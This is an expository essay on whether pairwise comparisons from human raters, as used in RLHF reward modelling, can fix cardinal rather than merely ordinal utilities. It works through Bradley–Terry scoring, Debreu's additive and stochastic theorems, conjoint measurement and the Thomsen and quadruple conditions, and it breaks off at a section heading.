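# Whether pairwise comparisons determine cardinal utilities over AI model outputs

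## Ordinal and cardinal utility, and how comparisons are used in training

Companies that build AI language models train them partly on human comparisons. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and a computer uses many such picks to give each answer a numerical score. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Economists and psychologists would call the scores utilities, which are numbers assigned to options so that preferred options get higher numbers. Since the early twentieth century, they have argued over how much such numbers can mean when the only evidence for them is people's choices.

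Suppose a rater compares three answers to a prompt asking why the sky is blue. Answer a is correct and clear, answer b is correct but hard to follow, and answer c is wrong. The rater prefers a to b and b to c, but this ranking doesn't show whether the gap between b and c is as large as the gap between a and b. Someone who mainly wants the truth and a teacher who needs something to read aloud to a class would both rank the answers this way. But the first would find b nearly as good as a, while the teacher may find b almost as useless as c.

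### What a ranking leaves open

An ordinal utility assigns the options numbers whose order is their only meaning, so any increasing transformation, such as the cube or the exponential, represents the same ranking. A cardinal utility assigns numbers that are unique up to the choice of zero and unit, so replacing u with αu + β, where α > 0, loses no information. This replacement is called a positive affine transformation. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is an example, since F = 1.8C + 32. The two scales have different zeros and units, but on both of them the step from 10 °C to 20 °C equals the step from 20 °C to 30 °C.

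For the three answers, with a on top and c at the bottom, the quantity that survives a positive affine transformation is

t = (u(b) − u(c)) / (u(a) − u(c)),

the position of b on the way from c to a. The β drops out of each difference and the α drops out of the ratio. Other increasing transformations will generally change t.

The distinction between ordinal and cardinal utility matters only when there are at least three options. Suppose there are two, a and c, and u(a) is greater than u(c). Subtracting u(c) from both scores and dividing by u(a) − u(c) turns them into 1 and 0, whatever they were before. Every utility that puts a above c is therefore a positive affine transformation of every other. An ordinal utility over two options is already cardinal, but only trivially, because there is a single difference and nothing to compare it with. If a third option b ranks between a and c, we can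 still set the scores of a and c to 1 and 0 by convention, but where b's score falls between them is a fact about the rater that has to be measured.

Ranking a above b and b above c does not determine how far b lies between c and a on a utility scale. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 for c, b and a put b halfway up, at t = 0.5, while scores of 0, 1 and 10 put it a tenth of the way up. A rater who always picks the higher-scoring answer makes the same picks under either set of scores. Ranking more answers does not help. If a rater places a hundred answers in one consistent order, with a first, c last and b somewhere between, b can still have any score t between 0 and 1. The answers above b can be scored between t and 1, and those below it between 0 and t, in ranked order, so that the scores reproduce all 4,950 pairwise picks.

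A person who takes the best option available doesn't need the middle utility t, but t matters when somebody must weigh one gain against another. Börgers and Postl (2009), in *Efficient compromising*, study two people who must agree on one of three alternatives. Their rankings are opposite and known to everyone, so each one's favourite is the other's worst, and both rank the compromise second. If each person's best alternative has utility 1 and their worst has utility 0, and the two people are weighted equally, either favourite yields a total of 1. The compromise is therefore efficient when the two middle utilities add up to more than 1, so knowing both rankings is not enough to decide which alternative to choose.

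Many economists came to hold that choices could never reveal more than a ranking. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, call this position ordinalism and trace it to Vilfredo Pareto and to later writers such as John Hicks, who found that the theory of consumer demand did not need quantities of utility. They break it into separate claims: that utility merely represents preferences, that preferences merely order options, and that choices merely inform an observer about that order. One can accept the first claim and deny the other two, which is how they read Patrick Suppes, a philosopher who worked on the theory of measurement.

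From the 1950s, Suppes looked for kinds of choice that would reveal differences in utility. In one, a rater chooses between b for certain and a coin toss between a and c. A rater who maximises expected utility takes b if t is above one half and the coin toss if t is below it. In another, a rater who has one copy of c and one of b chooses whether to trade the c for a b or the b for an a. This is close to the question about the sky answers, put as a choice. Suppes also considered how often a person picks one option over another, which is the closest of his three kinds of evidence to what AI developers collect.

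### Kinds of comparison data

The simplest comparison data record a single choice for each pair. These choices give a ranking at best, and only if the rater's preferences contain no cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, 2025) states that binary choices convey the direction of a preference but not its strength.

A ranking of several answers still gives only ordinal information. Raters for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, according to Lambert (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, but all 36 follow from one ordering, so t is as free as before. The pairs also overlap heavily as evidence. Lambert notes that simply shuffling them into the dataset makes the trained network overfit, meaning that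 it learns the peculiarities of its examples.

Repeated choices can reveal more than a ranking. When the same pair is offered many times, the share of trials in which a wins approaches a choice frequency, P(a,b), which is the probability that a rater offered a and b chooses a. Suppose b beats c in 73 trials out of 100 and a beats b in 73 out of 100. The steps from c to b and from b to a then have the same observed frequency, which a ranking could not show. Concluding that they are equal steps in utility requires further assumptions about how frequencies for different pairs are related, chiefly the quadruple condition.

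Many datasets also grade the strength of each preference. Lambert describes a five-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that has no option for a tie. If a rater calls a much better than b, and b slightly better than c, the grades show that the gap between a and b is larger than the gap between b and c, provided that "much" and "slightly" mean the same for both pairs. However, the most common practice is to discard the grade and keep only which answer won.

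Attempts to keep the strength of preference in training have had mixed results. For Llama 2, Meta added a margin to the training formula that grew with the strength of the stated preference. It removed the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) argues that such fixes lack a model of how people assign grades, and reports better results from treating the grades as ordered categories from the start. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) raises the concern that two earlier methods for using intensity of preference both take the intensity from a network trained on ordinal feedback. If the picks did not contain the strength of a preference, a network trained only on picks can add it only through its own assumptions.

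### From picks to a training signal

RLHF starts from a language model trained to predict text from a large body of writing. Developers first train it further on examples of good answers, so that it answers questions instead of continuing them. The model then writes two or more answers to each of many prompts, and raters compare them. Developers use the comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that returns a single number for a prompt and an answer. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for moving far from the starting model limits the effect of the reward model's errors.

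Training on comparisons is now one part of a longer process. Lambert describes it alongside training on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics, where a program can verify the answer without any comparisons. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the raters' choices, and in some datasets another language model makes the choices instead of a human rater.

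To get from picks to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a positive strength p, or equivalently a score u = log p, and sets

P(a,b) = p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(a) − u(b)))).

Equal scores give a frequency of one half, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Adding the same constant to every score changes no frequency, so pairwise data can identify only differences in reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The scores (0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 10) give the same ranking, but under this formula they predict different behaviour. A rater picks a over b 73 per cent of the time with the first set and practically always with the second.

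The size of the differences between scores matters in the last stage of training, because the algorithm is designed to raise the average score. If we ignore the penalty, a language model that gives answer a half the time and answer c half the time averages 1 under the scores (0, 1, 2), the same as a model that always gives b. Under (0, 1, 10), the first model averages 5 and the second still averages 1, so training would favour the model that is wrong about the sky half the time.

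### Existence, uniqueness and meaning

Three questions about a utility are easily confused. The first is whether any numbers fit the choices. No numbers fit if a rater picks a over b, b over c and c over a. The second is whether the sets of numbers that fit differ only in their zero and unit. The third is whether differences between the numbers measure how much better one answer is than another. Representation theorems answer the first two questions. Each gives conditions on choices under which a utility of a certain form exists, and establishes to what extent that utility is unique.

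Such a theorem does not establish what the utility differences mean. Baccelli and Mongin argue that a property of a utility gets its meaning only from the interpretation of the conditions used to derive it. If those conditions concern only frequencies of choice, the differences describe only those frequencies. A rater might pick a clean answer over the same answer with one typo 99 times in 100, yet care very little about the typo.

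Baccelli and Mongin call a utility relatively cardinal when it is unique up to a positive affine transformation within a given format of representation, and they show that even theorems about differences of preference establish no more than this. In the Bradley–Terry formula, for example, the scores (0, 1, 2) and the strengths (1, 2.72, 7.39) for outputs c, b and a describe exactly the same choice frequencies. Output b lies halfway between c and a when measured by scores but 27 per cent of the way from c to a when measured by strengths, so a claim about its position is incomplete unless it specifies the format. The frequencies do not determine whether to compare differences of scores or ratios of strengths. Baccelli and Mongin do not think this undermines cardinal utility, since a utility can represent differences in preference without being unique across all formats.

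Identification is distinct from estimation. A utility is identified if unlimited data would determine it uniquely under the stated assumptions. Estimation means approximating it from the data available. If a rater picks a over b in seven of ten trials, the Bradley–Terry estimate of the difference is 0.85; if the rater had picked a eight times, it would have been 1.39. More trials reduce this error, but they do not help determine a quantity that the data do not identify. A million more picks from the same consistent ranking would leave t as undetermined as before.

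A reward model nevertheless returns definite numbers in both cases. Suppose one rater compares each pair among a, b and c once, and picks consistently. The formula gives these three picks a joint probability of 0.47 under the scores (0, 1, 2), 0.73 under (0, 1, 10), and nearly 1 under (0, 100, 200). Liu and colleagues describe the usual fitting rule, maximum likelihood, which looks for the scores that make the observed picks most probable. Here, widening the gaps always raises the probability, and for any t between 0 and 1, wide enough gaps bring it as close to the maximum as one likes. A real network stops at finite scores. Their spacing then reflects what the network has learned from other prompts and answers, and how long training ran; Lambert gives a single pass over the data as the most common practice. One cannot tell from the scores alone whether the rater's choices support their spacing.

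In the literature, "three or more" can refer to either options or factors. Here it has referred to options, because t exists only when there are at least three answers. In a theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu, it refers to factors, which are the components of an option, such as the accuracy, clarity and tone of a single answer. The number of answers a rater compares therefore doesn't show whether Debreu's theorem applies. Two answers that vary in accuracy, clarity and tone have three factors, while twenty answers that a rater judges only as wholes have one.

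## Options made of three or more independent parts

A ranking of whole answers does not determine the middle utility t. But many options have several parts, and choosing between two options can require weighing a gain in one part against a loss in another. Suppose a rater who dislikes length has to choose between a clear answer of 400 words and a muddled answer of 300, both equally accurate. If the rater picks the clear one, the gain in clarity outweighs the extra hundred words. The rater has compared two differences without scoring either answer. With enough such choices, and some conditions on how they fit together, pairwise choices alone can determine a cardinal utility.

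*Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (Debreu, 1983; first published in 1960) derives cardinal utility in this way for options with independent factors. It also gives a separate derivation that uses choice frequencies and does not require options to have factors.

### Debreu's theorem for factors

Describe an option by a list x = (x₁, …, xₙ) with one level for each of n factors, and count every combination of levels as an option. For an AI answer the factors might be length, clarity and accuracy. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, proves Debreu's theorem in a slightly more general form than the original. It has five premises:

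- The order is complete and transitive. The rater can rank any two options or call them tied, and never ranks them in a cycle.
- The order is continuous. If one option is better than another, it stays better after any small enough change to either.
- The levels of each factor form a connected set, meaning one without gaps. An interval of numbers is connected, and a list of whole numbers is not.
- The order is independent. If two options have the same level of some factor, replacing that shared level with any other leaves the preference between them unchanged.
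- At least three factors matter, so that changing any one of them can make an option better or worse.

Given these premises, each factor has a utility function uᵢ such that the rater finds x at least as good as y exactly when

u₁(x₁) + … + uₙ(xₙ) ≥ u₁(y₁) + … + uₙ(yₙ).

This is an additive representation. Any other additive functions vᵢ that fit the same choices have the form vᵢ = αuᵢ + βᵢ, where α > 0 is the same for every factor and βᵢ can differ. Because α is shared, differences are comparable across factors. For example, an improvement in clarity may be worth twice as much as a certain cut in length, and that ratio stays the same under any change of scale. Moving one factor's zero could reverse a claim that accuracy contributes more to an answer's total than clarity does, so such claims are meaningless. The total for a whole answer is unique up to a positive affine transformation, so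 t has a definite value.

Independence is the main restriction on a rater's preferences. It is stated for options that share a level on one factor, but it extends to options that share levels on any subset of factors, because those levels can be changed one at a time without changing the preference. It also applies to trade-offs between factors. For example, a rater who prefers a clear 400-word answer to a muddled 300-word one when both are free of errors must still prefer it when both contain the same small error.

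Even a rater who judges answers by multiplying positive scores for accuracy, clarity and brevity satisfies independence, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The same choices therefore fit both a product and a sum, so the theorem fixes the utility only within the additive format. This is the relative cardinality that Baccelli and Mongin describe.

### Marking off equal steps

In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published additive conjoint measurement, an algebraic counterpart to Debreu's theorem. Fishburn (1970) presents the theory with proofs in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*. Their theory replaces continuity and connectedness with two conditions that are directly relevant to building a scale. The first, solvability, means that for any option and any choice of levels for all factors but one, some level of the remaining factor makes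 the new option exactly as good as the original. The second, the Archimedean axiom, is easier to explain once we have started building the scale.

Take the rater who likes short answers, and hold accuracy fixed. Start with a clear answer of 400 words, and shorten a muddled answer until the rater is indifferent between the two. Say this happens at 300 words. If u is the utility of length and v the utility of clarity, then

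u(400) + v(clear) = u(300) + v(muddled),

so the cut from 400 to 300 words is worth v(clear) − v(muddled). Now start with a clear answer of 300 words and shorten the muddled one again. If the tie comes at 225 words, the cut from 300 to 225 is worth v(clear) − v(muddled) as well. A third round, starting from a clear answer of 225 words, might end at 169.

The lengths 400, 300, 225 and 169 words form a standard sequence, which means they are equally spaced in utility, although the cuts between them are 100, 75 and 56 words. For this rater, a 300-word answer is halfway in utility between a 400-word answer and a 225-word one (t = 0.5), while by word count it would be at t = 0.57. If a length of 400 words has utility 0 and the improvement in clarity is the unit, the other three lengths have utilities 1, 2 and 3. Using a smaller improvement in clarity gives smaller steps, which we can use to find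 the utilities of the lengths in between.

The Archimedean axiom ensures that the steps eventually pass every length. Suppose they instead went 400, 300, 250, 225 and so on, with each cut half the size of the last, so that they never got below 200 words. If the rater preferred a 150-word answer to all of these, its utility would have to be greater than every whole number, which is impossible for a real number.

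Solvability in this form is a strong assumption. As Fishburn points out for two factors, it makes both utilities unbounded above and below, so however much clarity an output lost, some length would make up for it. In 1966 Luce weakened the assumption to restricted solvability, which requires a matching level to exist only when one available level makes the option too good and another makes it too poor. Wakker shows that the algebraic theorem, with this weaker assumption, covers every case that Debreu's theorem covers and some others.

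### Why two factors need a further condition

A scale built this way would mean little if another yardstick gave a different spacing. Suppose that correcting a small slip in a muddled answer is also worth a cut from 400 to 300 words. Write each answer as (length, clarity, accuracy). Then (400, clear, slip) and (400, muddled, flawless) both tie with (300, muddled, slip), so they tie with each other. Because they have the same length, independence implies that they still tie when both have 300 words. We know from the standard sequence that (300, clear, slip) ties with (225, muddled, slip). So (300, muddled, flawless) also ties with (225, muddled, slip), which means that correcting the slip is worth the cut from 300 to 225 words too, and both yardsticks give the same lengths.

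With length and clarity alone, this argument is unavailable. Independence then requires only that the rater's ranking of lengths be the same at every level of clarity, and the ranking of clarity the same at every length. Two-factor theorems add the Thomsen condition. For lengths a, b and c and degrees of clarity p, q and r, with ~ for indifference:

if (a, q) ~ (b, p) and (b, r) ~ (c, q), then (a, r) ~ (c, p).

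Any additive utility satisfies the Thomsen condition, because adding the equations for the first two ties cancels u(b) and v(q) and leaves the equation for the third. Double cancellation is the same condition with "at least as good as" in place of indifference.

*Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* (Gonzales, 2013) gives an example where independence holds but the Thomsen condition fails. The utility is x + y + min(x, y). If x is accuracy and y is clarity, this could describe a rater who gives extra weight to whichever attribute is weaker. Independence holds because more of either attribute is always better. The answers (0.5, 0.05) and (0.2, 0.2) tie at 0.6, and (0.2, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.05) tie at 0.8. The Thomsen condition would then require (0.5, 0.4) to tie with (0.7, 0.2), but their utilities are 1.3 and 1.1.

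The condition is named after the geometer Gerhard Thomsen. On a chart with one factor on each axis, the vertical lines, the horizontal lines and the indifference curves form three families. An additive utility exists if some stretching of the axes turns each family into parallel straight lines. In that case, certain hexagons drawn along the curves always close. Thomsen proved the result for smooth curves, Wilhelm Blaschke proved it in general, and Debreu built his theorems on it.

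When there are three solvable factors, the Thomsen condition follows from independence. Fishburn gives a full proof, and the case of exact ties is short. Let s be the accuracy of all the answers in the condition. By solvability, some other accuracy s′ makes (b, q, s′) tie with (a, q, s). Then

(a, r, s) ~ (b, r, s′) ~ (c, q, s′) ~ (c, p, s).

Replacing the shared clarity q with r in the tie that defines s′ gives the first tie. Replacing the shared accuracy s with s′ in (b, r, s) ~ (c, q, s) gives the second. The options (b, p, s) and (b, q, s′) both tie with (a, q, s), so they tie with each other, and replacing their shared length b with c gives the last tie.

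Independence is harder to satisfy with three factors than with two. Suppose the rater who wants balance also cares about a third attribute z, so that the utility becomes x + y + min(x, y) + z. Raising clarity from 0.2 to 0.4 adds 0.4 to the utility when accuracy is 0.7, but only 0.2 when accuracy is 0.2. The rater would therefore give up 0.3 of z for the clearer answer in the first case but not in the second, which violates independence. Testing independence is now enough to show that this rater's preferences aren't additive, whereas with two factors it took the Thomsen condition.

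### An answer as a combination of attributes

An answer's accuracy, clarity and length could serve as the three factors that the theorem requires, but only if every combination of their levels is possible. Probably no one can explain the colour of the sky accurately and clearly in five words. The three attributes must also cover everything that affects the rater's preference. If two answers match on all three and the rater prefers the one with the friendlier tone, tone is a further factor.

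A rater may well break independence by caring about style only when the facts are right. This rater prefers the clearer of two correct answers but is indifferent between two wrong ones, since both are useless. Another rater might prefer the more muddled of two wrong answers, believing that a clear falsehood misleads more people. In both cases the preference about clarity depends on the level of accuracy the two answers share, so no additive utility fits. Restricting the data to correct answers could restore independence, but only clarity and length would then vary, and the Thomsen condition would have to be tested separately.

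Text also varies in discrete steps, such as whole words or whole errors, so the levels are not connected. The algebraic theorem can still apply. In one of Wakker's examples, each of three factors has levels 1, 2 and 3, and a person ranks the 27 options by the sum of their levels. The tie between (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1) and the tie between (3, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 1) show that both steps in the first factor equal the same step in the second. This finite set of options determines a cardinal scale because the steps happen to match across factors.

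Assuming continuity without testing it can mislead. Wakker describes a person who ranks options with three factors, each at level −1, 0 or 1. The ranking is complete, transitive and independent, and all three factors matter. A scientist who had checked this much and assumed continuity would conclude that an additive utility exists. But the person is indifferent between (−1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 0), and between (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). If utility were additive, these ties would together require (1, 0, 0) to tie with (0, 1, 0), yet the person prefers (1, 0, 0). The observations therefore refute the premises jointly, though they don't show any single premise to be false. Continuity is more than a mathematical convenience here, because together with independence it has consequences that a few choices can contradict.

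The Thomsen condition does not solve the problem of coarse steps. Gonzales, in *Additive Utility Without Restricted Solvability on Every Components*, constructs a ranking of 16 options, made from two factors with four levels each. The table gives each option's place in the ranking, from 1 for the worst to 13 for the best, and tied options share a place:

| Level of factor 1 | Factor 2 at 0 | Factor 2 at 1 | Factor 2 at 2 | Factor 2 at 3 |
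|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 9 | 11 | 12 | 13 |

The ranking satisfies the Thomsen condition trivially, because no two ties in the table have the pattern to which it applies. But adding the equations for the ties in places 3, 4 and 9 would force (2, 3) to tie with (3, 1), and the ranking puts these in places 10 and 11. Ruling out every such contradiction in finite sets requires an infinite list of conditions, each involving more choices than the one before.

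To test a particular set of picks more practically, Fishburn suggests turning each observed preference into an inequality between sums of utilities and checking whether all the inequalities can hold at once, which a computer can do routinely. If they can't, some of the picks add up to a contradiction like the one in the table. If there are many solutions, the range of t across them shows how tightly the picks constrain it.

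### How many factors must be finely adjustable

An editor can change an answer's length or clarity by small amounts, but not the correctness of a date. Gonzales studied options that mix adjustable factors with discrete ones, such as medical outcomes, where money and length of life vary smoothly but states of health do not. He assumed independence, the Archimedean axiom, and the strong form of solvability for only some of the factors. If two factors are solvable and satisfy the Thomsen condition between them, an additive utility exists with a common unit for all the factors, however many of the others are discrete. If three are solvable, the Thomsen condition is unnecessary. The construction first holds the discrete factors at reference levels and builds scales for the two solvable ones. It then measures the utility of each level of a discrete factor by the change in a solvable factor that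 offsets it.

These requirements for an additive utility cannot be relaxed much. Gonzales constructs an order with only one solvable factor that meets the remaining conditions but has no additive utility. In another of his examples, two factors are solvable, a third has just two levels, and independence holds throughout, but the Thomsen condition fails. So if an answer is described by accuracy, clarity and length, and accuracy is simply right or wrong, independence alone does not guarantee an additive utility, even though the answer has three factors.

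Real answers satisfy solvability only within limits, since brevity and clarity can make up for only limited flaws elsewhere. Gonzales needs extra conditions when two factors are solvable in this restricted sense. One, the scaling axiom, requires that trade-offs between the solvable factors follow the same scale at every level of the other factors. Even under these conditions, he finds that the utility is in general somewhere between ordinal and cardinal.

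Gonzales, in *Additive Utility Without Solvability on All Components*, traces the failure of choices to determine cardinal utilities to discrete steps that are too large for the other factors to offset. Suppose clarity and brevity each contribute between 0 and 1 to an answer's utility, while accuracy contributes 0 if the answer is wrong, 4 if it is partly right and 9 if it is right. Clarity and brevity together can make up a difference of at most 2, so they never outweigh a step in accuracy. Replacing 0, 4 and 9 with 0, 3 and 303 therefore leaves every choice the same. But with clarity and brevity held fixed, the partly right answer's position between wrong (t = 0) and right (t = 1) drops from t = 0.44 to t = 0.01. The choices therefore determine only a ranking for accuracy, though they still determine cardinal scales for clarity and brevity.

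A developer may want a rater who never lets style make up for an error. From that rater's choices, the developer could learn how many extra words the rater would accept for an improvement in clarity, but not whether the rater considers a partly right answer nearly as good as a right one or nearly as bad as a wrong one.

### Bundles of answers to several prompts

The factors can also be prompts. A bundle might contain one answer to the question about the sky, one translation of a letter and one birthday poem, and the rater would pick the bundle they prefer. Independence is more plausible here than for the attributes of a single answer, because the quality of the poem doesn't affect how useful the translation is. Independence can still fail if two answers in a bundle contradict each other, or if one dangerous answer leads the rater to distrust the rest.

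Bundles also make solvability easier to satisfy. For each prompt, a developer could create a series of answers ranging from excellent to poor by starting with an excellent answer and removing or spoiling one point at a time. All three factors can then be adjusted in fairly small steps, and because the rater judges each answer as a whole, nobody has to define clarity or measure accuracy.

If bundles had an additive utility, the utilities of answers to different prompts would share a common unit, so a developer could tell whether correcting the sky answer is worth more than improving the poem. Whitfill and Slocum base an impossibility theorem on the fact that comparisons within single prompts can't settle such trade-offs.

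Raters seldom compare bundles, however. They usually compare answers to the same prompt. Given independence, these comparisons determine which of two bundles a rater prefers if one has the better answer to every prompt, but not if one has the better sky answer and the other has the better poem. Comparing bundles is also more work, since a rater comparing two bundles of three answers has to read six texts instead of two.

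### An experiment that would meet the premises

An experiment could use one rater and three unrelated prompts, each with 32 answers ranked from worst to best. The prompts should matter about equally to the rater, so that a better answer to one can offset a better answer to another. Otherwise one prompt would dominate, as accuracy did over clarity and brevity, and its answers would have no cardinal scale.

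The first condition to test is independence. The experimenter shows the rater two bundles that contain the same poem, records the choice, then replaces the poem in both with a much worse one and asks again. Fishburn advises deliberately trying to construct violations of conditions like this, because failing to find one lends the condition some support. Here that means choosing replacement poems likely to change how the rater judges the other answers, such as an offensive poem or one that contradicts the answer about the sky. Psychologists have run related tests for decades. Wakker's list of them includes a 1959 test by Adams and Fagot of a variation on the Thomsen condition.

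The next stage is a standard sequence. The experimenter keeps the poem fixed and chooses a modest improvement in the translation as the yardstick. The experimenter then combines the better translation with the lowest rung of the sky ladder and looks for the rung that makes an equally good combination with the worse translation. If each choice halves the remaining range, five choices locate the point among 32 rungs where the rater's preference switches. The next search starts from that rung, so a sequence of six steps takes about 30 choices. Because the rater has to pick a winner and can't report a tie, the switching point is used as an estimate of where the tie would be. This estimate can be off by as much as a rung, and the errors accumulate along the sequence.

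The sky ladder can be checked with an improvement in the poem that is worth the ladder's first step. This improvement should mark off the same later rungs as the translation did. The inequalities from all the rater's picks should also have a solution, and the resulting utilities should predict choices between bundles that the rater has not yet seen. This last requirement is demanding because a wrong model would have many chances to fail. In an exercise, Fishburn considers ten factors with ten levels each, which give ten billion options, although an additive utility needs only a hundred numbers to describe them. Ten prompts with ten answers each would be such a case.

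The procedure assumes that a rater gives the same response whenever the same choice is repeated. One mistaken response early in a search leads to the wrong part of the ladder, and every later step starts from that mistake. Repeating each question and using the majority response would reduce the effect of these mistakes. In 1976 Jean-Claude Falmagne introduced a version of conjoint measurement with probabilistic choices, which Wakker considers desirable for dealing with such errors.

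## Utility from how often each option is chosen

A rater who sees the same two answers twice may pick a different one the second time. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, list several ways to handle this. An observer can treat each reversal as an error or as a sign of indifference, although the second policy would probably leave people indifferent between almost all options. Davidson and Marschak instead make P(a,b), the frequency with which a is chosen over b, part of the theory. If a rater picks a over b nine times in ten but b over c only six times in ten, the utility gap between a and b may be larger than the gap between b and c. The second derivation of cardinal utility builds on this idea and needs no factors.

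Psychologists had already measured sensations in a similar way. Caldini (2022), in *On the notion of measurable utility*, describes how Ernst Weber looked for the smallest change in a weight or temperature that people can detect, and how Gustav Fechner then used this change as the unit of a scale of sensation. A later rule was that differences are equal if people notice them equally often, unless they notice them always or never. Davidson and Marschak apply the same rule to utility. Psychologists can compare the sensation of a weight with its physical weight in grams, but answers to a prompt have no such physical scale.

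### Utility differences and the quadruple condition

Suppose we know the frequency P for every pair in a set of answers. A utility u represents these frequencies by differences if, for any answers a, b, c and d,

P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d).

The four answers need not all be different. By convention P(a,a) is one half, so two answers have the same utility if the rater picks each half the time. The definition uses only the order of the frequencies. A pair with a frequency of 0.8 must be further apart in utility than a pair with a frequency of 0.7, but the definition doesn't set how much further, so the link function can be any increasing function.

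If we add u(b) to both sides of the inequality on the right and subtract u(c) from both, it becomes u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d). Turning both versions back into frequencies gives the quadruple condition:

if P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d), then P(a,c) ≥ P(b,d).

The condition no longer involves utility, so an experimenter can test it by measuring four frequencies. A rater could violate it. Suppose a is answer b with a typo corrected, while c and d explain the colour of the sky in quite different ways. The rater picks a over b 95 per cent of the time, because they differ only in the typo, and picks c over d 65 per cent of the time. The quadruple condition then requires the rater to pick a over c at least as often as b over d. But the typo may hardly matter when the explanations differ. If the rater picks b over d 60 per cent of the time and a over c only 48 per cent of the time, no utility can represent these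 frequencies by differences.

Strong stochastic transitivity follows from the quadruple condition. Suppose P(a,b) and P(b,c) are both at least one half. Then P(a,b) ≥ P(c,c), so the quadruple condition gives P(a,c) ≥ P(b,c). Also, P(b,c) ≥ P(a,a), so the condition gives P(b,a) ≥ P(c,a), which is equivalent to P(a,c) ≥ P(a,b). P(a,c) is therefore at least as large as both P(a,b) and P(b,c). Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, considers strong stochastic transitivity more intuitive and the quadruple condition arguably less compelling as a standard of rational choice.

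If utility differences represent the frequencies, an observer can also rank answers that the rater has never compared. A rater who picks a over c more often than b over c must have a higher utility for a than for b. *Time will tell* (2018) uses this kind of inference for a class of models that goes back to Debreu and includes logit and probit, the two most common statistical models of choice. An observer who doesn't know the link function can infer only that the rater would pick a over b more than half the time. According to *Time will tell*, that observer can predict the exact frequency by also recording how long each choice takes.

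### Debreu's theorem for choice frequencies

Debreu published his theorem in 1958, in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*. Its premises include the quadruple condition and solvability, which here concerns frequencies. If the rater picks a over one answer 60 per cent of the time and over another 90 per cent of the time, then for every percentage in between, the set must contain an answer over which the rater picks a exactly that often. Davidson and Marschak's account of the theorem also includes the premise that P(a,c) depends continuously on P(a,b) and P(b,c), so a tiny change in those two cannot make P(a,c) jump. Ryan's more recent statement of the theorem needs only the quadruple condition and solvability.

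Under these premises, there is a utility whose differences represent the frequencies, and it is unique up to a positive affine transformation. The middle utility t therefore has a definite value, which we can find without assuming a link function. Plotting each frequency against the corresponding utility difference then gives the link function.

To determine t from frequencies, we set u(a) = 1 and u(c) = 0 and look for an answer m such that P(a,m) = P(m,c). Davidson and Marschak call m a stochastic midpoint. The steps from c to m and from m to a are equal and add up to 1, so u(m) is one half. We then compare b with m. If the rater picks m more often, b lies in the lower half, so we find the midpoint between m and c, which has a utility of one quarter, and compare b with that. After five such comparisons we know t to within 1/32. Any other utility with the same values for a and c must match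 u at every midpoint, and therefore at b.

Davidson and Marschak prove a version of the theorem for sets of options they call stochastically continuous. In such a set, every two options have a midpoint and two further conditions hold. An Archimedean condition, one of the two, lets us divide any gap into equal steps so small that the rater's choices across each step are as close to fifty-fifty as we like. On a stochastically continuous set, a utility of differences exists if and only if the quadruple condition holds.

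Solvability helps to prove the theorem, but a utility can exist without it. Ryan gives an example in which the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the person picks the larger of two different numbers with a frequency of 3/4 plus a quarter of their difference. The numbers serve as utilities, but solvability fails because no pair has a frequency between 1/2 and 3/4. Every pair still has a midpoint in the set, and those midpoints determine the scale in the way just described.

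### Earlier theories of utility differences

Economists considered comparisons of utility differences long before anyone derived them from choice frequencies. In 1909 Pareto wrote that a consumer might know which of two changes increases satisfaction more, but he thought such judgements too imprecise for science. Baccelli and Mongin recount that the economist Oskar Lange took up the remark in 1934 and argued that these judgements would make utility cardinal, but his proof was unsound. In 1936 the mathematician Franz Alt stated axioms for comparisons between pairs of options and derived a utility function from them, in one of the earliest representation theorems.

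Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, likewise take as given which of two differences in preference is larger. Their eleven axioms include an Archimedean axiom and one that requires a midpoint between any two options. They prove that the resulting utility is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

Suppes and Winet propose an experiment that uses Suppes's method of offering trades. A housewife who owns none of six similarly priced appliances receives a toaster and a floor waxer. She must then trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. A series of such trades can compare the difference in utility between any two of the appliances with the difference between any other two. Suppes and Winet acknowledge that six appliances cannot satisfy their axioms, which require endless midpoints in utility,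 but they expect larger numbers of appliances to come closer to satisfying them.

Suppes and Winet's theorem compares the sizes of differences but not their direction. A choice frequency also gives the direction, since the better option is chosen more than half the time. Suppes later rewrote the axioms in terms of frequencies, and Davidson and Marschak obtained their theorem by proving that stochastic continuity and the quadruple condition together imply all of the rewritten axioms. *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* cites Lange as well as Suppes and Winet. The older approach is still in use. Caldini proves a theorem for people who can rank both options and differences between options, provided that the set of options has no gaps and some countable subset of it comes arbitrarily close to every option.

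Debreu's theorem only requires a rater to pick the better of two answers many times. The more often the rater picks one answer over the other, the larger the difference in utility is taken to be. The rater doesn't have to judge which of two improvements is larger, as the theorem of Suppes and Winet requires.

### Three answers

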